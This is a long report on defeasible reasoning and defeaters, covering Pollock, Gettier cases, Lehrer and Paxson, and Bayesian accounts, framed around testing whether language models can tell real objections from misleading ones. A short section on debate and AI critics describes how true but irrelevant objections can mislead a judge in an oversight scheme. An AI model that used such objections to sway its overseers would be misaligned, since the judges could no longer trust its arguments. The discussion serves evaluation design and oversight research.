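# Can language models tell which objections defeat an argument?

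## What does it take for a fact to defeat an argument?

In epistemology, a defeater is a fact or argument that can remove the support for a conclusion. Most everyday arguments can be defeated because they support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. But many true and unfavourable facts only look like defeaters, because they are irrelevant to the conclusion or have a good answer. Language models have to tell the difference whenever a user disputes an answer. The same skill matters for supervising AI, since in some proposed schemes one AI system raises objections and a person or another model decides which of them count.

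### A bridge and some objections

The argument "The bridge is safe, because yesterday's inspection passed it" (A) gives a good reason to drive across. It is also defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so further information can remove the support. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, contrasts such arguments with deductive ones, where nobody can retract the conclusion without also retracting a premise. With A, someone can come to doubt that the bridge is safe while still believing that it passed inspection.

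If we add B, that the inspector's gauge was miscalibrated, the pass gives us very little reason to believe the bridge is safe. But B is not evidence that the bridge is unsafe, because a faulty gauge can pass sound bridges as well as weak ones. B is therefore an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

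Then comes C: "The gauge was recalibrated that morning," before the inspector set out. B may still be true of the gauge the night before, but it no longer bears on the inspector's readings, so the pass counts again. Philosophers call this reinstatement, the return of a conclusion to good standing when its defeater is itself defeated. C doesn't support any conclusion about the bridge by itself, so it would be of no use to someone who had never heard of B and had no worries about the gauge.

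D is a different matter: "A bridge of the same design closed last year." This is true and it sounds bad, but the other bridge closed for repainting. Paint has no bearing on whether this bridge will hold, so D leaves the support for A where it was. D is merely suggestive evidence, a true statement that seems to count against a conclusion but changes nothing once everything relevant is in view. If the other bridge had closed because its girders were failing, the very same sentence would have been a reason to worry, so nobody can classify D from its wording alone. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* also separates genuine defeaters from misleading ones, truths that would remove someone's justification if learned alone, but only by pointing towards something false.)

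Finally, suppose a load test this afternoon found a crack in a main girder. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. The state of the gauge hardly matters any more, and C does not counter this new evidence.

### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. H. L. A. Hart used it in the late 1940s for contracts, which can meet all the usual conditions and still be void because of fraud, for example. Roderick Chisholm brought it into epistemology in 1957. John Pollock introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting, which Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, date to a 1970 paper. Pollock developed the distinction in a 1974 book and later worked out a formal theory of which arguments survive their defeaters. He dates this theory to 1978 in *Epistemology*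 and to 1979 elsewhere. He didn't publish it until 1986 and 1987, because he doubted that other philosophers would care and didn't know that AI researchers had taken up the same problem.

His 1986 book has a general definition of a defeater, which *Appendix*, a commentary on Pollock in the Gifford Lectures archive, quotes and discusses. Let P be a reason for someone to believe Q. Then R is a defeater for that reason if and only if

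- R is logically consistent with P, and
- P and R together are not a reason for that person to believe Q.

For the bridge, P is "it passed yesterday's inspection" and Q is "it is safe". If R is B, both conditions hold, because the bridge can have passed on a bad gauge, and a pass on a bad gauge is no reason to think it safe. If R is D, the second condition fails, because the pass is still as good a reason as before once we know about the repainting. The consistency condition also rules out objections such as "There was no inspection yesterday". This would ruin the argument if true, but it contradicts the premise, so it is not a defeater in this sense.

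*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) gives a version of this scheme in which R rebuts when it is a reason for denying Q, and undercuts when it is a reason to doubt that P would not be true unless Q were true. In Pollock's standard example of undercutting, a thing looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then we learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. This removes the reason to believe that the thing is red, but it doesn't show that the thing is some other colour because, as Pollock points out, red objects look red in red light too. Argument A depends on the claim that the bridge would not have passed unless it were safe, and B is a reason to doubt that claim, so B undercuts A.

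Other researchers proposed another kind of defeater, in which an argument from more specific information defeats an argument from less specific information. For example, most birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety is also a penguin, and most penguins do not fly. Pollock replied that every convincing example of this was an undercutting defeater. In Tweety's case, facts about penguins undermine the inference from facts about birds in general. They also give a separate reason to think that Tweety does not fly, so one piece of information can undercut and rebut at once, as real objections often do.

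Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a further belief about what the original belief is based on, whereas a rebutting defeater needs no such belief. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock's account. Whichever account is right, the force of B depends on an easily overlooked background fact, that the inspector relied on the gauge. If the inspection was purely visual, B has no more force than D.

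The vocabulary is less settled than the ideas. Walton (2013), in *Argument Attack, Rebuttal, Refutation and Defeat*, concluded that writers on argumentation do not use terms such as "attack", "rebuttal" and "defeater" precisely or consistently enough to give useful advice on refuting arguments. "Defeater" is harmfully ambiguous here, because it can mean either something of a kind that can remove support or something that does remove it in the end. This report uses "defeater" in the first sense, and "actual defeater" for a defeater that still removes the support once everything else known is counted, including replies to it. B is an actual defeater until C turns up, and after that it is still a defeater but not an actual one.

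### Why the rest of the evidence matters

So we can't tell whether a fact defeats an argument from the fact and the argument alone. Graham and Lyons write in *The Structure of Defeat* that what a person is ultimately justified in believing depends on the total evidence, and that a defeater succeeds only if nothing else in that evidence defeats it. They add that defeat need not happen in sequence. Examples usually introduce defeaters one after another, as the bridge story did, but someone who learns of B and C together, or of C first, should reach the same conclusion.

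Pollock illustrates reinstatement with an example about swans. A person who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells this person that some are not, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom the person regards as very reliable, reports that Herbert is incompetent. We can settle this by working backwards from the argument that nothing attacks, which is Simon's report. It stands, so it defeats Herbert's testimony and reinstates the conclusion that all swans are white. The bridge example works the same way, from C to B to A.

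Without Simon, the method cannot start, because the observed swans and Herbert's testimony now count against each other. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) considers what a person should believe when two such arguments are equally good. He imagines two equally reliable friends, one who says it is raining outside and one who says it is sunny, and he thinks the only rational course is to believe neither. Some AI researchers had defended systems that pick a side at random, because an agent often has to do something. Pollock replied that this confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Choosing at random between two equally attractive picnic sites is fine, but a doctor whose evidence is split evenly between two diseases should not treat one of them at random, since the wrong treatment may be worse than none. The doctor can see this only by first admitting that they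 don't know which disease the patient has.

When many arguments interact, deciding which to accept requires a formal calculation, and Pollock repeatedly changed his mind about how to do it. His 1986–87 system, for instance, gave wrong results for arguments that support defeaters for their own steps. Prakken and Horty observe that his account of defeat itself stayed essentially the same throughout, so the two kinds of defeater are better established than any particular rule for combining their effects.

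Whether a fact defeats an argument also depends on how strong each is. The commentary in *Appendix* describes someone who dimly remembers once seeing the moon from the floor of a deep canyon, then learns that the world's leading expert on deep canyons believes it is never visible from there. This person should trust the expert over the dim memory. But if they were in the canyon last night and distinctly remember seeing the moon, the same opinion may not be enough to defeat the memory. In Pollock's later systems, as Prakken and Horty describe them, an attempted defeater succeeds only if it is not weaker than its target.

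Other objections are too weak to overturn a conclusion but still have some force. Graham and Lyons complain that Pollock's classic definitions exclude these objections by treating defeat as all or nothing. Pollock fixed this in a 2001 paper by allowing a weak defeater to lower the degree of justification without removing it. If a colleague vaguely recalls that the inspector's gauge was slightly off once last spring, it is sensible to be a little less sure that the bridge is safe and still drive across. I would not want a test of reasoning to penalize that as stubbornness.

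### Two ways to get it wrong

Tracking defeaters means giving up a conclusion when there is an actual defeater, keeping it when there is none, and doing so for the right reason. Giving up a conclusion is different from believing the opposite. Someone who has heard only B should have no view on whether the bridge is safe. If they conclude that it is unsafe, they have noticed the objection but misjudged what kind it is.

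There are two basic errors. One is to miss an actual defeater, which here means sending traffic over a bridge that nobody has good reason to trust. The other is to accept a false one, which means closing a sound bridge because a different bridge needed paint. Avoiding either error is trivial for anyone who does not mind committing the other. Consider a model that yields to every objection and a model that yields to none:

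| Known besides the pass | Right response | Always yields | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (bad gauge) | Give up | Right | Wrong |
| B and C (gauge fixed in time) | Keep | Wrong | Right |
| D (other bridge closed for repainting) | Keep | Wrong | Right |
| Crack in the girder | Give up | Right | Wrong |

Each model gets two out of four, and neither score depends on the content of the objections. Suppose a tester wants to know whether models can admit mistakes, and writes 100 items, 90 of which contain an actual defeater. The model that always yields scores 90%. A tester who worries that models give in to pressure might reverse the proportions, and then the model that never yields scores 90%. Either result would look like good reasoning. A tester can avoid this problem by including both sorts of item and reporting two figures: the share of actual defeaters that a model accepts and the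 share of false ones that it resists. The model that always yields would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Even a balanced test can reward the wrong reasoning. A model given the pass example with B and D should abandon the conclusion because of B, but a model that responded only to D would give the same answer. The tester can tell these apart by deleting B and asking again. The right answer is now to keep the conclusion, and a model that was responding to D will still abandon it. Similarly, a model that keeps the conclusion after reading B and C may have understood that C answers B, or it may have ignored both. If the tester deletes C, a model that understood will abandon the conclusion, while one that ignored both will still keep it.

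### Debate and critique

Debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for a single answer, which may be wrong. The hope is that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can recognise it after each side has looked for flaws in the other's case. The judge still has to decide which of those flaws are real. In a debate about the bridge, one system might cite the inspection, its opponent might raise B, the first might reply with C, and the opponent might move on to D without mentioning the repainting. Neither would have said anything false, but a judge who counts objections, or who remembers the last one best, would close a sound bridge.

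An AI critic has the narrower job of looking for faults in another system's answer. The judge then reads the answer and the critique and decides whether to accept the answer. This can help a great deal when the answer is long or technical and its faults are hard to spot. But almost any answer has some true and unfavourable fact about it, so a critic under pressure to find faults can almost always produce a D. The simplest version also has no opponent to supply C, so a judge who does not know about the recalibration has to think to ask about it. Accepting every criticism would mean rejecting good answers along with bad ones, while dismissing every criticism would make the critic useless.

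## When is a true and unfavourable fact only misleading?

The bridge's closure stops looking like an objection once we learn that it was closed for repainting. Some true facts are harder to deal with, because anyone who learned them and nothing else should give up the conclusion, even though the conclusion is true and the original evidence for it was good. Epistemologists encountered such facts in the 1960s while trying to define knowledge.

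### Knowledge that no further truth would defeat

Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge, because it may be true only by luck. In a well-known example discussed in *Thought, Selections* (Harman, 1973), Mary's friend Mr Nogot tells her that he owns a Ford, shows her the ownership certificate and reminds her that she saw him drive up in it. She concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. In fact Nogot's car has just been repossessed, but another friend, Mr Havit, owns a Ford that Mary doesn't know about. Her conclusion is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

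The defeasibility theory of knowledge explains why. It holds that knowledge is justified true belief that no further truth would defeat. "Nogot does not own a Ford" is true, and Mary would lose her justification if she came to believe it. *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (de Almeida and Fett, 2016) defends the theory and describes the justification needed for knowledge as "truth-resistant", meaning that a person who has it could go on learning truths without losing it. Mary's belief is still reasonable, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a defeater that a person is unaware of stops their belief from being knowledge but doesn't make it unreasonable.

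### Tom Grabit's mother

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson developed a version of this theory in 1969 and described the case that poses a problem for simple versions of it. A witness sees Tom Grabit, whom they know, take a book from a library shelf, hide it under his coat and leave. Tom did steal the book. Elsewhere, Tom's mother says that he was far away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. She is a pathological liar, there is no twin, and the witness has never heard of her.

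Most people would say that the witness knows who took the book. But it is true that Tom's mother said he had a twin, and a witness who learned only that would no longer be justified in blaming Tom rather than the twin. So on the simple theory, the witness doesn't know. This can't be right, because it would let anyone destroy a stranger's knowledge by telling a lie in an empty room. If we also tell the witness that the mother invented the twin, the sighting is as good a reason to blame Tom as it was before.

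The problem can arise without a lying mother. Harman points out that for any conclusion, there is some truth that would overturn it if learned alone. If such truths counted against knowledge, nobody could know anything. For example, suppose we are 99% sure that a bridge is safe, and that ticket 481516 has, unknown to us, won a lottery with a million tickets. Then it is true that either ticket 481516 won or the bridge is unsafe. If we learned this and nothing else, we would compare a one-in-a-million chance that the ticket won with a one-in-a-hundred chance that the bridge is unsafe. The second is ten thousand times as likely, so we would become almost certain that the bridge is unsafe.

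### Attempts at a definition

Lehrer and Paxson's solution was to restrict which truths can defeat. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*, sets out the versions they went through. In the final one, where p is the evidence that justifies a person in believing h, a statement q defeats that justification if and only if

- q is true,
- p and q together do not completely justify the person in believing h,
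- the person is completely justified in believing that q is false, and
- the person is also completely justified in denying any logical consequence of q that, together with p, would fail to completely justify h.

The third condition accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. Mary has excellent grounds for denying that Nogot has no Ford, and her reasoning depends on them. The witness has no grounds for any opinion about what Tom's mother has been saying.

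The fourth condition rules out some combined statements. Suppose the witness has good evidence of having been born in Miami, but was actually born elsewhere. Then "I was not born in Miami, and Tom's mother said he was away" is true. The witness is justified in denying this statement because of its first half, and the statement does damage because of its second half. But the second half follows from the whole statement and would do the damage by itself, and the witness has no grounds for denying the second half, so the combined statement doesn't count.

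This definition gets both cases right, but it makes defeat depend on what someone already has reason to deny. A driver who doesn't know how engineers inspect bridges may have no grounds for an opinion about gauges. The fact that the gauge was faulty then fails the third condition, even though it made the inspection worthless. Lehrer and Paxson could answer that the driver does have grounds for denying that the inspection was unreliable, and that its unreliability is the truth that defeats the argument. Even so, the definition is awkward to use for someone who has to judge a particular objection and wants to know whether the gauge matters.

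Peter Klein looked instead at how a defeater works. On his account, as de Almeida and Fett present it, a misleading defeater always works through a falsehood. The mother's statement supports the false claim that Tom's twin took the book, and that claim conflicts with the witness's belief. De Almeida and Fett use the term "restorer" for a further truth that removes this support, in this case that the mother is making it up. "Nogot does not own a Ford" works without a falsehood, since it directly contradicts something Mary was relying on.

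For a true fact to be merely misleading, the damage it does to an argument has to depend on a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a genuine defeater will not "presuppose, suggest, or depend upon some falsehood", which is too strict if we take "suggest" literally. Nogot's lack of a Ford might well suggest to Mary that none of her friends has one, which is false, but her original reasoning would fail even if she never thought this. Klein's idea also implies that if a conclusion is true, any truth that counts against it purely by rebutting it, rather than by undercutting the reasoning for it, is misleading, because it supports the false claim that the conclusion is false.

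The bridge example fits this account. Suppose the inspector's gauge was miscalibrated overnight and a technician fixed it before the inspection. The overnight fault threatens the argument only by suggesting that the gauge was still wrong during the inspection, so it is a misleading defeater from the moment of the repair, whether or not anybody has heard about the repair. But a driver who has heard only about the fault should still stop relying on the inspection, because how a person should respond to a defeater depends on the evidence they have, even if the defeater is in fact misleading.

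John Turri objected in 2012 that once the theory allows further truths to cancel defeaters, it admits the cases it was meant to exclude. His example involves a lecturer and a student's Lamborghini, but the same argument works for Mary. The truth "Nogot does not own a Ford" removes her justification, but adding another truth, "Havit owns a Ford", restores her justification for believing that one of her friends owns a Ford. If that cancels the defeater, the theory implies that Mary knew all along.

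De Almeida and Fett reply that Turri leaves out a crucial requirement for a restorer. In their reconstruction of Klein, a restorer has to contradict the falsehood through which the misleading defeater works. Nogot's lack of a Ford doesn't work through a falsehood, so there is nothing for Havit's Ford to correct. Havit's Ford gives Mary a new reason, but her old one is still defeated. I think this reply succeeds, and the distinction between restoring an old reason and supplying a new one is useful well beyond the definition of knowledge. If a critic says that the gauge was faulty and the engineer answers that the bridge passed a separate load test, the bridge may well be safe, but the objection to the original argument still stands.

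Richard Feldman's counterexample is about what it means to "add" a truth. Smith is in his study and knows that his radio is off, while a station is playing a Neil Diamond song. Smith could have learned about the song only by having the radio on, and then he would not be justified in believing it was off. So if we ask what Smith would be justified in believing had he learned about the song, an irrelevant fact about a radio station appears to destroy his knowledge. De Almeida and Fett accept that this refutes Feldman's version of the theory, but they say that under the historical theory, we add the truth to Smith's actual beliefs and hold everything else fixed. Then the song makes no difference, since radio stations broadcast whether or not Smith is listening.

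### Evidence that someone has not seen

Harman's best-known case suggests that misleading evidence can affect whether a person knows something even if she never encounters that evidence. An assassin kills a political leader. A reporter sees it and phones in the story, and Jill reads it in the newspaper. Meanwhile the leader's associates, fearing a coup, have announced on national television that the bullet missed the leader and killed a secret service agent. Everyone but Jill has heard the announcement, and those who have also seen the paper may not know what to believe. Harman thinks that Jill doesn't know about the assassination, because it is implausible that she should know simply by lacking evidence that everyone around her has.

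He then changes one detail. As the associates are about to speak, a saboteur cuts the wire to the transmitter, so only the conspirators in the studio hear them. In this version, Harman says, Jill does know. The announcement has the same content in both versions and would be equally misleading if she heard it. Harman gives a similar pair of cases about a friend, Donald, who is in Italy but writes you letters claiming to be in San Francisco. He says that you don't know where Donald is if the letters are unopened in your pile of mail, but you do if Donald never sent them.

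Harman admitted that he couldn't formulate a criterion that separates these cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several candidates. Unseen evidence might matter when most of the person's community has it, when it is easy to get, or when the person would have it if they had met their intellectual obligations. Each candidate fits some of the examples. For instance, the announcement is common knowledge, but the letters are not.

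Klein was less sure that Jill lacks knowledge, because her situation is so similar to the library witness's. He asked what we should say if newspapers had repeated the story about Tom's twin, and whether the number of false reports would matter. He allowed that if enough previously reliable sources contradict a belief, that alone may defeat it.

Richard Foley pressed the same point with Klein's own example of Loretta, who has correctly worked out that she owes $500 in tax. Her accountant means to write that her return contains no errors, but because of a typo the letter says that it does. Loretta hasn't opened the letter. Klein took this to be an ordinary case of knowledge despite a misleading defeater. But suppose that if she had opened the letter and phoned the office, a supervisor and two colleagues would have vouched for the accountant's accuracy. Some people now hesitate to say that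 she knows what she owes. De Almeida and Fett respond that verdicts on such cases legitimately vary and that a good theory should leave room for this. That may be so, but then we can't use the theory to decide which verdict to give.

### Facts, states of mind and things one ought to know

Part of the difficulty is that "defeater" covers three different things, which Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, distinguish:

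- A **factual defeater** is a truth that would make a belief unjustified if added to the person's beliefs or evidence, whether or not the person is aware of it.
- A **mental-state defeater** is something in the person's own mind, such as a belief or an experience.
- A **normative defeater** is a doubt or belief that the person ought to have, given the evidence available to them.

Tom's mother can supply any of these kinds of defeater. If she tells her story in another town, only the first kind is in question, and her lie doesn't affect the witness's knowledge. If she tells it to the witness, who has no reason to distrust her, the witness should stop being sure that it was Tom. Her lying makes no difference until the witness finds out about it. An unread transcript of her testimony on the witness's desk may be a normative defeater if reading it is part of the witness's job.

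Philosophers disagree about the last two categories. Alvin Plantinga thinks that even an irrational belief can defeat a rational one. On his view, someone whose cognitive disorder makes them believe their head is made of glass has a defeater for their belief that they are flesh and blood. Graham and Lyons argue that psychological and normative defeaters, as Jennifer Lackey defines them, do not exist. Many epistemologists have adopted Lackey's version of the distinction.

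A language model answering a question about a fixed text is most like the witness who has heard the mother speak. We can make this comparison without settling whether models have beliefs, because the text can serve as the evidence. A tester who mentions the faulty gauge but leaves out the repair can't fairly mark a model wrong for no longer relying on the inspection. Such a test can measure how a model responds to defeaters in the text, but not whether it is sensitive to facts that nothing in the text or its training would reveal.

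Testing normative defeaters requires a different set-up. The tester can give the model a search tool or a second document that it may or may not open, and see whether it looks for a repair record before answering. Background knowledge complicates even the simple test, since a model may have learned something relevant about a real bridge in training. Using invented cases reduces this problem. The wording also matters, because "Tom's mother says he has a twin" gives the model testimony to evaluate, while "Tom has a twin" presents the twin as a given.

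### Why not ignore all contrary evidence?

If misleading evidence can take away knowledge, it is tempting to protect knowledge by refusing to listen. Saul Kripke devised a puzzle that appears to justify doing just that, and Harman introduced it to the literature. Applied to the witness, it goes like this:

1. The witness knows that Tom stole the book.
2. Any evidence that Tom didn't steal it is evidence against something true, so it is misleading, and the witness can work this out.
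3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
4. So the witness should disregard any future evidence that Tom didn't steal the book.

The conclusion is absurd, since we know many things and are not entitled to ignore evidence against them. Harman replies that the argument overlooks how getting the evidence can change what we know. Before Tom's mother speaks, the witness knows that any testimony in Tom's favour would be misleading. After hearing her, the witness may no longer know that Tom did it, and so may no longer know that her testimony is misleading. In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson calls this appeal to defeat the standard solution.

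Kripke was not satisfied, because his puzzle was also about what to resolve in advance. While the witness still knows that Tom did it, the witness could leave the room before Tom's mother testifies. Harman's reply explains why the witness can't dismiss her testimony after hearing it, but not what is wrong with leaving. A natural answer is that a policy of leaving would also protect all the beliefs that people wrongly take to be knowledge, and people usually can't tell which those are. This is a good reason to stay and listen, though it doesn't identify a false step in the argument.

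### Sceptics about defeat

Harman's solution requires that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. Some philosophers deny that it always does, even in the cases that seem clearest. In *Unreasonable knowledge*, Lasonen Aarnio (2010) imagines Suzy, who sees in normal light that an object is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that the lighting is red and would make the object look red whatever its colour. Suzy ignores this and still believes that the object is red. The usual verdict is that she no longer knows that it is.

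Lasonen Aarnio tests this against the view that knowledge is belief that is safe from error, meaning that the person could not easily have held a relevantly similar false belief. Suzy's original belief was safe because her eyes and the light were both fine. If she keeps the belief on the same basis, it is hard to see why it would become less safe. Baker-Hytch and Benton argue that even if "looking while ignoring a warning about the light" counts as a new method, it can be about as reliable as looking. So Suzy may still know that the object is red. Lasonen Aarnio nevertheless thinks that she is unreasonable and open to criticism, because a disposition to ignore such warnings serves people badly across normal cases.

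Baker-Hytch and Benton also argue against the idea that a defeater works by making a belief less probable on the person's evidence. If Suzy's evidence includes the fact that the object is red, nothing anyone says about the lighting can lower the probability that it is red. If her evidence is only that the object *looks* red, the lighting does matter. But that evidence fits "it isn't red but looks red" at least as well as it fits "it is red", so they doubt that it could have given her knowledge to begin with. The second half of this argument is less convincing, because any evidence fits perfectly with the hypothesis that the conclusion is false and the evidence occurred anyway. The same argument would therefore cast doubt on all learning from evidence.

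Baker-Hytch and Benton explain our intuitions by starting from the rule that one should believe only what one knows. It follows that people who come to think they don't know something should stop believing it, even if they do know it. This explains what is wrong with Suzy's belief if she accepts the warning and believes her eyes anyway. It gives less reason to criticise her if she dismisses the warning as irrelevant, since she then never comes to think that she lacks knowledge. Baker-Hytch and Benton recognise that their view differs from Lasonen Aarnio's here. The difference seems to favour Lasonen Aarnio's view, because Suzy is, if anything, more dogmatic when she dismisses the warning than when she accepts it.

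Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, argues that both sides have misdescribed what happens. Before the warning, Suzy judges the colour simply by seeing it. Once she starts to worry about the light, she reasons consciously from how the object looks and how likely it is that the light is normal, and this new basis can't give her knowledge. She has lost her original basis even though the warning exposed no weakness in it. This account is plausible for someone who takes the warning seriously but harder to apply to someone who hardly registers it, although Nagel holds that the basis shifts in every case of defeat. Simion, in *Defeat*, responds to the sceptics differently, by arguing that defeaters are indicators of ignorance. Her account puts knowledge first, as Baker-Hytch and Benton do, but still allows for defeat.

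This dispute matters less for testing models than it may seem, because Lasonen Aarnio's stubborn Suzy is right about the colour and still deserves criticism. Suppose a model answers correctly, and a user objects with a detailed, credible report that happens to be false. A model that never yields will keep the correct answer, and a test of accuracy alone will give it full marks. To test whether a model weighs objections, the tester has to score its response against the evidence it was given, even if that means marking down a correct answer.

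## Can probability separate defeating evidence from suggestive evidence?

A tester who scores a response against the evidence needs a standard for how much that evidence supports, and probability theory offers one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that beliefs come in different strengths, called degrees of belief or credences. Bayesians treat these as probabilities and use Bayes' rule to work out how new evidence should change them.

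### One object and two defeaters

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis, even if it sounds alarming.

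Suppose there is a 20% chance that an object is red. Red objects look red 90% of the time and other objects look red 10% of the time, which allows for occasional odd lighting. The object looks red. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds that it is red rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the probability rises to 9/13, or 69%.

Then we learn that a red light is shining on the object and that everything looks red under it. The object would look red whatever its colour, so its looking red has a ratio of 1 and the probability returns to 20%. (This assumes that the light is no more likely to be red when the object is.) Alternatively, suppose the light is normal, but a witness says that the object isn't red, and witnesses are nine times as likely to say this when it's true as when it's false. The witness's ratio is 1/9, which takes the odds from 9 to 4 back to 1 to 4, and the probability back to 20%.

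So an undercutting defeater and a rebutting defeater can lead to the same number. The difference appears when a second person, whose mistakes are independent of the first person's, also looks at the object and sees red:

| | Red light | Contrary witness |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | 20% | 20% |
| After one look | 69% | 69% |
| After the defeater | 20% | 20% |
| After another look | 20% | 69% |

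The second look cancels out the witness's testimony, but it adds no evidence if the light fools everyone. The two objections also differ when nobody has looked. The testimony alone would lower the probability from 20% to under 3%, while learning about the light alone would leave it at 20%. A tester could use either variation to check whether a model has understood an objection or only lowered its confidence.

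The arithmetic also handles objections that remove only part of the support. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lamp is red, and the 90% and 10% figures apply to a normal lamp. The object then looks red 95% of the time if it is red and 55% of the time if it isn't. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7, so looking red raises the probability that it is red to only 30%.

### Defining defeat

On Pollock's definition, a fact defeats a reason for a conclusion if the two together are no reason to believe it. Jake Chandler pointed out in *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013) that this has a problem when the defeater also supports the conclusion, because it makes defeat symmetrical. If two facts each support a conclusion, one can't defeat the other's support without having its own defeated, since defeat in either direction means that the two together don't support the conclusion.

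An example adapted from Pryor (2013), *Problems for Credulism*, shows why this is wrong. Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, and Ursula says that Ernie is just guessing. Suppose Ursula adds that she has seen Precious, and it is a bird. Her statement removes the support that Ernie's gave, while his doesn't affect the support from hers. But the two statements together are still a good reason to think that Precious is a bird, so on Pollock's definition neither defeats the other.

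Chandler offers a simple replacement for the definition. To handle the case of Ernie and Ursula correctly, a replacement has to test whether Ernie's testimony still makes a difference once we have heard Ursula's. It doesn't, but hers still makes a difference once we have heard his.

The probability also need not fall. If we start at 20% and each statement would have a ratio of 9 by itself, we reach 69% after Ernie speaks and stay there after Ursula speaks, because her evidence exactly replaces his. Matthew Kotzen's account of undercutting allows for this. On his account, a fact undercuts evidence if the evidence confirms the conclusion less strongly given that fact than without it. Philosophers disagree about how to measure strength of confirmation, and Kotzen accepts that each measure gives its own notion of undercutting.

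The choice of measure matters even in the simple case of the red-looking object. The look has a likelihood ratio of 9 with or without the contrary witness. But it raises the probability that the object is red by 49 percentage points without the witness (from 20% to 69%) and by only 17 with the witness (from 3% to 20%). Measured in percentage points, then, the witness undercuts the look, even though the witness said nothing about eyesight or lighting. The likelihood ratio separates the two kinds of defeater much better.

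Kotzen also discusses defeaters that both undercut and rebut, such as the news that Tweety is a penguin, and evidence that loses its force because it is redundant. If one newspaper copied its story from another, the copy adds no evidence beyond the original, even if the story is accurate.

Merely suggestive evidence fits into the same scheme. Suppose we are 90% sure that the design of the bridge whose sister bridge closed last year is sound. If the design is sound, the sister bridge had a 10% chance of closing, always for repainting. If it is unsound, the chance was 20%, with 10% for repainting and 10% for failing girders. A closure is therefore twice as likely if the design is unsound, and learning of it lowers our confidence to 82%. When we learn that the closure was for repainting, our confidence returns to 90%, because repainting was equally likely either way, which makes the ratio 1.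 The closure was a reason for mild concern until we knew more, but it is merely suggestive because its ratio is 1 once we know everything relevant.

### Weisberg's objection

These calculations used "the object looks red" as the evidence. But people often see an object and become more confident that it's red without first forming a belief about how it looks. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases in 1965. The experience directly changes the probability of "it is red", say from 20% to 69%, and the rule then adjusts the probabilities of the person's other beliefs. It doesn't change how probable each of those beliefs is if the object is red, or how probable it is if the object isn't. Philosophers call this property rigidity.

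Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, showed that rigidity can make undercutting impossible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the light is red, whether or not the object is. Rigidity keeps both figures at 5% after we look at the object. The colour of the light therefore still has no bearing on the colour of the object, so when we learn that the light is red, the probability that the object is red stays at 69% instead of returning to 20%. Pryor raised the same difficulty.

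Requiring that the order of the evidence not matter makes the problem worse. In Weisberg's example, a glance at a jellybean raises the probability that it is red from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. A theorem of Carl Wagner's implies that if order doesn't matter, the glance must multiply the odds by 81 whether it comes first or second. So even someone who already knew that the lights were red would have to raise the probability from 10% to 90% on seeing the jellybean.

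Going back to "it looks red" as the evidence solves the problem only if beliefs about appearances can't be undercut. Weisberg argues that they can be, for example by a call from a neurology lab saying that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, agrees that retreating to appearances just "moves the bump in the carpet".

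### The replies

The most popular reply is that Weisberg gave Jeffrey's rule the wrong input. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, and Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, all argue along these lines. On Miller's version, the experience should set probabilities for combinations of the object's colour and the possible defeater. In our example, with a 5% chance of a red light beforehand, the right probabilities after the look are:

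| | Normal light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Object is red | 65.4% | 3.8% |
| Object is not red | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The object is still 69% likely to be red overall. But if we learn that the light is red, only the right-hand column remains, and the probability that the object is red falls to 3.8 out of 19.2, or 20%, as it should.

According to Miller, Weisberg concedes that richer inputs give the right results, but complains that someone has to work out what the experience implies about the lighting before applying Jeffrey's rule, when the rule was supposed to determine this. Miller answers that no version of the rule could ever do so. The rule spreads a change in some beliefs to the others, and it has never included instructions for getting from an experience to the initial change.

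Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, goes further and denies that there was a puzzle. If the experience only makes Sophia more confident that a sock is red, then she doesn't know that her eyes had anything to do with it. For all she knows, she had a lapse of rationality, so news about the lighting gives her no reason to change her mind. This is convincing, and it fits the bridge example, where a faulty gauge matters only if the inspector relied on it.

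Gallow prefers a new rule, under which the evidence an experience provides depends on which background theory is true. In his example, Sabeen is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and thinks a cube is equally likely to be red or green. The cube then looks red to her. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if the lighting is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour. Her new probability for red is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, and it returns to 50% if she learns that the lighting is a trick.

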